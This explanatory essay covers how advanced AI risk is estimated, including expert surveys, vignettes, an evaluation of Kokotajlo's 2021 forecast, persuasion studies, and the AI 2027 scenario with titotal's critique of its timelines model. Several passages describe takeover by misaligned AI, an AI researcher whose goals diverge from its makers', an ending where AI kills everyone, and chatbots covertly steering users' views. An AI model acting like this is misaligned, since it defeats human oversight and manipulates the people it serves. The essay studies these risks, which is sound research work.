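# How advanced AI risk is studied: scenarios, expert surveys, historical analysis and critiques of the research agenda

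## Why advanced AI risk is hard to measure, and the methods used instead

Researchers who study advanced AI risk try to estimate how likely it is that artificial intelligence far more capable than today's will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. The term includes a future in which people live on, even comfortably, but have no say in what happens next. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so researchers cannot estimate its likelihood from how often it has happened. They instead use written scenarios, expert judgement and the record of earlier technologies.

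*Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a reference page that the research group AI Impacts last revised in 2024, describes several ways AI could lead to disaster. The most discussed is takeover by misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those of the people they are supposed to serve. In this scenario, AI systems outperform people at valuable work, including strategy, and gain control either through a sudden plan or by slowly accumulating money and social power. The slower route overlaps with a gradual loss of human influence, in which institutions hand over one decision after another without any machine seizing power. AI could also be misused by groups with murderous aims, which have always been short of talented people willing to help them. That shortage would limit them less if they could buy skilled machine labour for any purpose. Finally, an AI arms race could end in open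 conflict between the United States and China, or in an accident with weapons that AI helped to design.

AI Impacts considers the takeover argument the most suggestive of these, though not conclusive. It also lists general objections: nobody has tested this style of reasoning against experience, extinction is so rare that any estimate should start very low, and there are few concrete, plausible accounts of how it would happen.

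An estimate of AI risk should include a date as well as a route to catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and in May 2022 he put the probability at more than 10%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the informal term for such estimates, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about 10% within roughly a century. It lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, less than a thousandth of Ord's figure.

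### What aviation has and AI lacks

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI. If the severity is fixed at the existential level, only the probability has to be estimated. In commercial aviation, estimating the probability of an accident is mostly a matter of counting past accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, and eight of them were fatal. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

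A base rate is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. The choice of class matters a good deal even when data is plentiful. In 2025, the accident rate per million flights was 1.32 overall, 4.08 for turboprops, 7.86 for African carriers and 14.96 for African carriers' turboprops. All four rates are correct, and each could be applied to a turboprop flight by an African carrier. The narrowest class resembles that flight most closely, but its rate is based on only five accidents.

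Advanced AI has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate its risk. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, explains that data on past events cannot yield the risk of the most severe catastrophes, because they have never happened. Their absence is also weak evidence that the risk is low. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of a century without a strike is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67%, so an analyst with a hundred years of records would probably find no strikes and underestimate the risk. Near misses can correct the estimate if astronomers can count them. Human extinction could never appear in such records,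 because nobody would be left to record it.

Other industries have estimated risk without a long record of disasters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure. Its analysts split the accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them in a logical tree. If two independent safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, both fail together one time in ten thousand. This method requires engineers to list the ways a system may fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI working in open-ended surroundings. Touzet and colleagues add that developers make a model by fitting billions of variables to data, not by assembling parts they understand. The assumption of independence does not hold either, since a criminal whose first hundred phishing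 attempts fail learns from them before making the next.

Carlsmith's estimate applies the same decomposition to an argument by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises. He warned that a longer chain can lower the estimate because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while ten give 35%. The risk could also be higher than the product because a catastrophe could occur without every premise being true.

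Calculated risks also inherit the faults of the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert's figure is really the probability of the outcome given that the expert's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but the argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

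*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) contends that the contrast between AI risk and engineering risk is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks must often act on contested judgements. This seems right about decisions, since not knowing how often a danger occurs is no reason to treat the risk as zero. But those engineers could examine seals recovered from earlier shuttle flights, while researchers cannot examine an AI system that does not yet exist.

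Advanced AI risk is also hard to measure because the technology changes while people study it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to revise them to keep up with developments.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, an early expert survey at the American research institute RAND, Gordon and Helmer (1964) conceded that critics might accuse their method of producing self-fulfilling or self-defeating prophecies. Their panel on war proposed 42 measures for keeping the peace, and the median respondent thought that vigorously pursuing the ones he favoured would cut the ten-year risk of a major war by a quarter. If governments had taken this advice and reduced the risk, the original forecast would have looked too pessimistic. Beard and colleagues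 deal with this problem by assuming that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now, an assumption they suspect generally overstates the danger.

### Probability without frequencies

A statement such as "10% by 2070" expresses a degree of belief, not a frequency. The speaker considers the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. Such beliefs must still follow the rules of probability. If new evidence is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, and the 10% should rise to about 18%. When evidence is sparse, the result can depend mostly on the starting estimate, whereas in most sciences there is soon enough evidence that the starting estimate no longer matters. Beard and colleagues found that every source in their review that discussed the threat from AI relied at least partly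 on subjective opinion.

Researchers usually summarise a group of experts' answers with the median, the value with half of the answers on either side. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5%, while the single 50% answer raises the average to 13.6%. But Beard and colleagues point out that medians do not combine as one person's beliefs should. Suppose three experts put the chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it then causes extinction at 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the experts' own overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

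Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten occur. According to Beard and colleagues, a few hours of training can make most people reasonably calibrated about their own uncertainty, but few people who publish existential risk estimates report having had any. They also note that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did much worse on questions more than twelve months ahead. Accurate predictions about next year's elections are therefore rather weak evidence that someone can predict events in 2070.

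A single event is weak evidence of whether forecasts are well calibrated. RAND's war panel gave a median probability of 10% for another major war within ten years, and none came. That result had a 90% chance if the 10% forecast was sound, but it would also have matched a reckless forecast of 0.1%.

### Scenarios, experts and history

Scenario writing took shape during the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described step by step how a crisis might turn into nuclear war. He and Anthony Wiener later wrote *The Year 2000*, a survey of possible futures. Muehlhauser (2016) assessed the book's technology forecasts in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Others did not aim to predict the future. The commission behind *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) meant to suggest "alternative futures" among which people could choose, and in the early 1970s planners at the oil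 company Shell used stories of a supply shock to make managers think through a crisis in advance. CFG, which modeled its work partly on Shell's scenarios, began with nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI automates its own research. Nine conditions allow 512 combinations, which the team cut to around ten types of future. It dropped the cases in which powerful, freely downloadable AI models exist without large-scale misuse because they mattered less for policy, not because they were unlikely. The share of scenarios that end badly is therefore not a measure of how likely a bad outcome is.

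In AI research, a vignette is a short, concrete story written to test whether an abstract view can be made plausible in detail. Writing vignettes also addresses the complaint that such stories are scarce. A scenario forecast, such as AI 2027, adds predicted dates and figures. Detail opens both kinds of story to criticism, but it also makes the whole story less likely to come true exactly as written, even if it makes the story more convincing.

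Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people for probabilities or dates in a structured way. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which *How to train your oracle* (Dayé 2018) traces to experiments at RAND in the early 1950s. In one of them, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States (Heise, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*). *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey 1968) lists the method's essential features as anonymous answers, a summary of the group's opinions between rounds, and a statistical result. Opinions usually converge. In a later four-round study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 replied, 42 of them RAND staff or consultants. When participants were asked when drugs that change personality would be in wide and accepted use, the median answer moved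 from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1984–2050 to 1980–2000. The organisers had reworded the question between rounds and could only guess how much of the movement that explained.

The panels could agree and still be wrong. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, credits them with foreseeing artificial organs and automatic translation, but they expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, and it had reached 7.8 billion by 2020. They also expected that by 2000 machines would be able to read an IQ test and score above 150. Most later work on AI has used a simpler design, in which many people answer once and the organisers report the median. Efforts to build engineering-style models of AI risk also depend on expert judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this modelling as nascent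 compared with that in other safety-critical industries, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on experts to judge how much a language model's help changes each step towards a harm.

The remaining method is to compare AI with past technologies. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves to data on how quickly farmers in different American states adopted hybrid maize. In 1965 the historian Bruce Mazlish edited a volume that used the railway as an analogy for the space programme. AI risk researchers have followed both examples. Some count cases, asking how often past technologies improved in sudden jumps or how often societies declined to build something they could have built. Others study one episode closely, such as the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The conclusions depend on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen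 for comparison, and there is no agreed one for a technology that might do its own research. CFG considers all historical analogies to be of limited use because AI is progressing so quickly.

Findings from this work feed into research agendas, which are documents or shared understandings about which problems a field should work on and why. If experts rate takeover as a greater risk than misuse, that is a reason to study how AI systems acquire their goals before studying how to keep the systems from criminals. If history shows that governments can halt a technology, work on treaties looks more promising. Agendas also affect what gets measured. Jackson and colleagues drew up their agenda with help from a workshop of 22 experts, and limited it to catastrophic misuse in cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction, plus part of the problem of losing control of AI. A field that followed this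 agenda would measure those dangers first and leave the gradual loss of human influence unmeasured for longer.

### Three questions for every case

For a result from any of these methods, a reader can ask what information it is based on, what would show it to be wrong, and how soon anyone could know. IATA's accident rate is based on accident reports and can be checked against the next year's count twelve months later. RAND's population forecast was based on the judgement of a panel of about fifteen people, and censuses refuted it within a few decades. Carlsmith's figure is much harder to check. It is based on a chain of premises and one philosopher's confidence in each, and a world that reaches 2070 unharmed would be compatible with a risk of 10%, or even 30%. Intermediate claims, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given year, can be shown to be wrong sooner if they are written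 down precisely enough to check.

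## The AI Impacts vignettes project and "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021)

A vignette about the next five years is easier to check than a probability for 2070, because the first events it describes can be checked almost immediately. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) gives five purposes for writing such stories. The first is to test abstract views, both about safe outcomes and about extinction. AI Impacts also hoped that writers would develop better intuitions by working through the details, and that readers would notice recurring themes. It meant the collection to show the range of plausible futures, so that people's thinking would be less biased towards a few of them, and to give others stories to use.

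A writer drafts a vignette, then asks for comments on its realism and revises it until the objections subside. In June 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to try this at a two-day online event he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. His examples of useful objections included "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants didn't need literary skill or realistic views, since criticism would improve whatever they wrote. However, objections to an unrealistic story may also subside if the critics share the writer's assumptions and so don't question them.

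Kokotajlo's own contribution became the project's best-known story. He published *What 2026 looks like* (2021) that August, after what he later remembered as about two months of half-time work. Most fiction, he argued, starts from an ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas he wanted to work forwards. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. In the notation of probability:

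P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × … × P(2026 | 2022 to 2025)

Choosing the most likely next step each time does not guarantee the most likely story overall. Suppose event A has a 60% chance of happening this year and event B has a 40% chance, so a writer working forwards would choose A. If A could lead to four equally likely sequels, each story that begins with A has a probability of 15%. If B has a 90% chance of leading to one particular sequel, that story has a probability of 36%. Kokotajlo expected reality to depart from his story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed vignette from 2021 that had done better.

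### The story against the record

For 2022, Kokotajlo described large models that companies had trained on text, images and video, then tuned to answer questions and hold conversations. These chatbots were fun but erratic, and had few important uses. He also introduced "bureaucracies", programs that divide a task among several AI calls. Developers now call these programs agent frameworks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the chapter was close on both substance and timing.

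In the 2023 chapter, the hype is "insane", the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue repays that cost within about a year. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo and counted the revenue forecast as a clear success. OpenAI was earning more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, which few people had expected in 2021.

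The chapter on 2024 has a more mixed record. Kokotajlo's estimate of about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations for the largest training run was close, since xAI trained Grok-2 that year with about 3×10²⁵. He also predicted a contest between the United States and China over chips, although the American export restrictions came in late 2022, well before he expected. But he wrongly expected the excitement to fade as chatbots ran out of new users, and the chip shortage to ease as new factories opened. Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only about three could make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

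Kokotajlo predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering, which describes that year's reasoning models well. He was wrong about how AI would learn to act on its own. In his story, companies train language models on games, and the milestone is an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. An AI called Cicero reached a strong human level in 2022, but he recalled that it did so only when its opponents did not know they were playing a machine. The agents of 2025 came mainly from training on mathematics, programming and web research. He correctly predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, and that people would argue about what the results meant.

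The final chapter begins with useful AI assistants arriving. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, and world economic growth has not yet accelerated. Kokotajlo told Collier that the number of users was already in the billions, and that he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He had also imagined assistants that would play video games with their owners. He said he got this wrong because he hadn't worked out the economics, since processing live video is expensive and the feature would bring in little money.

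Kokotajlo most often illustrates the method's benefits with a section from the same chapter. Once he had written that everyone was talking to chatbots, he had to consider what the chatbots would say when people asked about their feelings. He predicted that companies would first train them to give dull denials, and that users would then push for more interesting answers. Chatbots did give such denials, and companies later diverged. Anthropic shaped a distinct character for its models, while OpenAI presented its own more as a tool. Kokotajlo thinks his forecast was partly right but gave too much weight to market forces.

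The published text leaves out the most important prediction, which Kokotajlo described in a later note. His unfinished chapter on 2027 had AI taking over, with explosive technological change between 2027 and 2029. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to be at least twenty years away had found the story reasonable without noticing that it was leading to an AI takeover. He returned to those years in AI 2027, a scenario forecast he published with several colleagues in 2025.

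### Grading the whole essay

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. A more careful count, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), split the chapters on 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and rated 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. (Its totals row lists eight and six for the last two groups because of an addition error.) The share rated fully correct fell each year, from seven of nine predictions for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024.

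These are good results for a story whose author did not expect most of its details to come true, but the scoring was rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on it, relied mainly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, later a co-author of AI 2027. A statement as vague as "the hype is building" counted as one prediction, the same as the figure for the largest training run. Graders can also disagree about the same sentence. The evaluator listed the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss because developers had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

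The evaluator had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (December 2026), Nardo reached the same view of the full essay, and argued that the people who forecast AI capabilities well did so by extending steady trends, which politics lacks. The chip contest is a partial exception, since that forecast was geopolitical and proved right in direction. The chip factories are also an exception, because Kokotajlo's mistake there was about an industry rather than about society.

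### Propaganda and persuasion

The largest error is in the predictions about propaganda. In the story, governments use language models to produce it cheaply, campaigns train models on opinion polls to learn what content changes minds, and companies reward chatbots for moving users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into territories under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have founded a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program, social network and payment system.

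Nothing on this scale happened. Elon Musk bought Twitter and Donald Trump launched Truth Social, but many left-wing users stayed on Twitter, and AI did not drive either change. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He suggested that technology companies had lost interest in steering political debate. He was still very uncertain how much covert influence there is, because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results.

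He was right that AI would become persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

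Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children.

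But the participants in these experiments had sat down for a conversation designed to persuade them, while Kokotajlo's chatbots covertly nudge people who came for something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested almost exactly this kind of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

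The experiment gives a good reason why persuasive AI has not produced the politics that Kokotajlo described. People rarely ask a chatbot to change their minds, and it cannot make them listen. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise found no evidence that the strong effects in studies carry over outside them, and in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) reached the same conclusion more tentatively. The experiment does not rule out the whole mechanism, because Kokotajlo imagined companies training their systems for years on measured changes in opinion and applying them to news feeds as well as chatbots. A one-point shift could also matter in a close election, if rival systems did not cancel it out.

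### Why a convincing story is usually false

The central objection to vignettes is that every added step makes the whole story less likely, as with Carlsmith's chain of premises. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. At 95% per step, the chance is still only about 60%. If each of the 35 predictions in the 2025 evaluation had been 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all of them coming true would have been about 2.5%.

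Readers tend not to feel this. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. People often make this judgment, but it can't be right, because each event happens whenever both do. In one of their experiments, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break, and gave higher probabilities. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

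Tversky and Derek Koehler also found in 1994 that people's estimates of the chance that someone died of natural causes were lower than the sum of other people's estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Describing the parts of a possibility, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, makes it seem more likely. A vignette describes one future in detail and groups all the others under "something else happens", so readers will probably overestimate the likelihood of the future it describes.

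Unpacking can also correct an error. Someone who has never thought through how AI could take power may underestimate the chance for that reason. If their estimate rises after they read a vignette, the rise alone does not show whether the story removed an error or introduced one. One remedy is to read an equally detailed story with a different ending before settling on a number.

In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo agreed with the objection that a detailed scenario is extremely unlikely to come true literally. He defended writing one as a way to test whether a view is coherent. Writers sometimes find a hole in the plot that they can't fix, or discover that a possibility that had seemed absurd could come about through ordinary steps. He also argued that the real future may broadly resemble the story even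 where the details are wrong.

The numbers support part of this defence. If the ten steps are independent, eight of them will happen on average, and there is an 88% chance that at least seven will. A theme can also come true by routes the writer never considered. Suppose the theme is certain if the whole story happens, and has a 50% chance otherwise. Its probability is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.5, or about 55%, five times that of the story.

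The defence works only if the theme can come true without every step. Kokotajlo's forecast of capable AI agents held up even though his Diplomacy storyline was wrong, because companies had a strong incentive to build agents and more than one way to train them. A takeover in 2027, by contrast, would require AI that could both greatly speed up its own development and escape human control. If either condition failed, the takeover would not happen, even if the scenario had been accurate about chatbots in 2023. The 11% figure still applies to any conclusion that needs every step.

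The theme must also be fixed in advance, or almost any outcome can be made to fit it. In a comment on the 2025 evaluation, Kokotajlo conceded that the Mormon internet he had predicted had not happened, but half-jokingly wondered whether Twitter's new owner and Truth Social meant that things were "basically on track". He noted the counter-evidence in the same comment, and by 2026 he was calling the forecast a failure.

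### Which stories get written

A collection of vignettes can also be biased in which scenarios it covers, however carefully each story is written. One of AI Impacts' aims was to reduce bias by filling out the space of possible futures, but it stated that it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios. If volunteers write whatever they find interesting, the collection will have many stories about the futures they tend to imagine and few or none about the rest. If fifteen of twenty stories ended in takeover, that would not make takeover 75% likely, because the proportion would reflect what the twenty writers chose to write about.

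The existing scenarios are a poor sample even of what informed people believe. Kokotajlo told Sun that a later contest for new scenarios had drawn about 15 entries, mostly of low quality. He particularly wanted detailed stories from people who expect AI to go well, and complained that such people rarely explain how developers will make the systems safe or who will control them. He thought dozens of people could have written something as accurate as his 2021 essay, but that most of them were too busy building AI or trying to make it safe.

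Accurate forecasts are also more likely to be remembered, and people still discuss *What 2026 looks like* largely because so much of it came true. If many people had written five-year vignettes in 2021, one would probably have looked impressive by luck and received the most attention. Few people did, which makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. A fair test would grade every vignette from the same workshop, including the forgotten ones.

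One alternative is to list conditions and combine them, as the Centre for Future Generations later did. Its team still had to decide which combinations to keep. Another is to ask many researchers how likely they consider each type of scenario, as in a 2020 survey. Both approaches can show that a type of future is missing from the collection, but someone must still write the story before anyone can test whether it is coherent.

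### The scenario forecasting workshop

Lifland and others later ran a workshop that treated scenarios more explicitly as forecasts, and published the materials in March 2024. Kokotajlo recalls that at the 2021 event, some people wrote dated timelines while others wrote fiction about a character's day in 2035. At the later workshop, everyone was asked to write a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. Participants then reviewed and revised their work in groups of three.

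In the discussion, participants imagined that a colleague's scenario had come true up to a certain stage, then estimated when superintelligence would arrive, how likely humanity was to lose power, and how likely a good future was. These conditional questions partly avoid the conjunction fallacy, because nobody has to judge whether the whole story is likely. They can also show where two people disagree, for example when both expect the same events for three stages but draw opposite conclusions from them.

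Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey said the workshop had been a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought its main benefit was getting people to do an exercise they had already wanted to do. Romeo Dean and a fellow organiser ran a slightly modified version for a student group at Harvard, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours that alternated between silent writing and talking. They dropped the probability questions about other participants' scenarios, and believed this improved the event. They also asked for forecasts of AI scores on seven standard tests as of 31 January 2025, so that each scenario would include some claims anyone could check within a year or so. Seven proved too many for the time available, and the organisers concluded that about three would have been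 better.

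## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Kokotajlo's second scenario reached far more readers than his first and came with published models that others could test. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) described how AI might go from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They worked forwards to an ending, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

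*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In January 2027, a system called Agent-2 triples the pace, and Chinese spies are by then planning to steal OpenBrain's models. A summary posted with the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a tenfold speedup by mid-2027, followed by Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher whose goals differ from those of its makers. The authors first wrote a "race" ending, in which AI kills everyone, then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

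AI 2027 expresses the speedup as an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The authors attributed about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power. The multiplier covers only the algorithms, so a multiplier of 1.5 raises the overall pace by about 25%. It can't stay high forever, because research eventually hits diminishing returns. If human researchers would have reached that point after five to ten years, AI working 100 times faster would reach it in 18 to 37 days.

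*AI 2027* originally took its date from Kokotajlo's median forecast for general human-level AI. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the single most likely year. A year with a 20% chance can be the most likely one, even though the event will probably happen in another year. The team kept the dates because rewriting the story would have taken a long time without changing its implications. Other details were less likely still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the story's account of the AIs' eventual goals, since any specific guess about them would be improbable.

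### The models behind the date

The team published separate forecasts of timelines, computing power, security, AI goals and the speed of progress once AI automates coding. It wrote these alongside the scenario and used the timelines model mainly to check that 2027 was plausible. The team estimated that it put about 5% as much work into that model as into the scenario, but the model received most of the criticism.

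*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and 5% of the company's computing budget is enough to run 30 copies of it per human engineer. The paper's first method extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. METR rates tasks by how long they take people. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, and in March 2025 the longest was 15 minutes.

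Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours, which is ten doublings away. At a constant rate, ten doublings take 45 months. But both forecasters gave a probability of 40% or more to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

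T(n) = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

If each doubling is faster than the last, ten doublings take 29 months. Lifland set the requirement at ten years of work, or about 16 doublings, which takes 73 months if the doubling time stays constant and 37 if it shrinks. The model then adds time for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracts time because AI will help with the research.

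The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds the estimated number of months needed to overcome each remaining obstacle, such as working in very large codebases. Lifland's median was 2027 by the first method, 2028 by the second, and 2030 after allowing for geopolitics, the economy and other outside factors. Jurkovic's corresponding medians were 2027, 2027 and 2028.

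### What titotal found in the code

In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist examined the program line by line in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The first objection was to the shape of the faster curve. Each doubling of the time horizon takes 90% as long as the one before, so all the doublings together never take more than 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, whatever horizon it starts from. When another user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

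The authors later answered that an AI with such a short horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, which would shift the whole curve to the right. This fix is sensible, but it means that the starting horizon and the doubling time depend on each other, whereas the program let users change one without changing the other.

The model also included no uncertainty about two important inputs, the 15-minute starting point and the 10% reduction per doubling. Changing the reduction to 5% lengthens Lifland's 37 months to 51, and changing it to 15% shortens them to 28. titotal found little reason for choosing 10%, and Lifland added uncertainty about the reduction in his next version.

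titotal ran the model backwards to test whether it fit the past. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic believed AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The mismatch came from a bug in how the program raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5. It was supposed to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but it interpolated the whole number and got 3.06, so AI began speeding up research much too early. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median by about nine months.

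Two other findings concerned presentation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it and relied instead on dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The team had also widely shared a graph as its prediction, although the graph did not come from the model. Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative.

titotal then drew six curves through METR's 11 data points, each with a plausible story behind it. One reached a superhuman coder in mid-2026, another not until the 2030s, and one never did. titotal endorsed none of them, and this part of the critique has aged well because it does not depend on any bug. With so few points, the choice of curve determines the answer, and the data can't make that choice. More data has since helped a little. For Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, researchers fitted several kinds of curve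 to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted points it had not seen. Three measures had sped up, and a pair of separate straight lines described them best. For time horizons, that means a jump to a faster constant doubling rate, which was one of titotal's six stories, and not doublings that keep getting shorter.

### Whether a weak model is better than none

Lifland replied under titotal's essay for himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding errors and defended the model as the "least bad" one available. Publishing the model showed readers where the dates came from and let other people improve it, as at least one did. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher had released a simplified version of the team's later model.

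The debate then turned to how people should use such a model. titotal was happy for people to build toy models, but objected to presenting one as rigorous research when readers were basing life decisions on it. Ben West asked which better model those readers should use. Gregory Lewis answered that they could combine many models, including ones in which progress stalls, and give this one very little weight. Another commenter disputed the idea that having any model is better than having none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's. A formal model can be worse than no model if people stop doubting it because it is precise.

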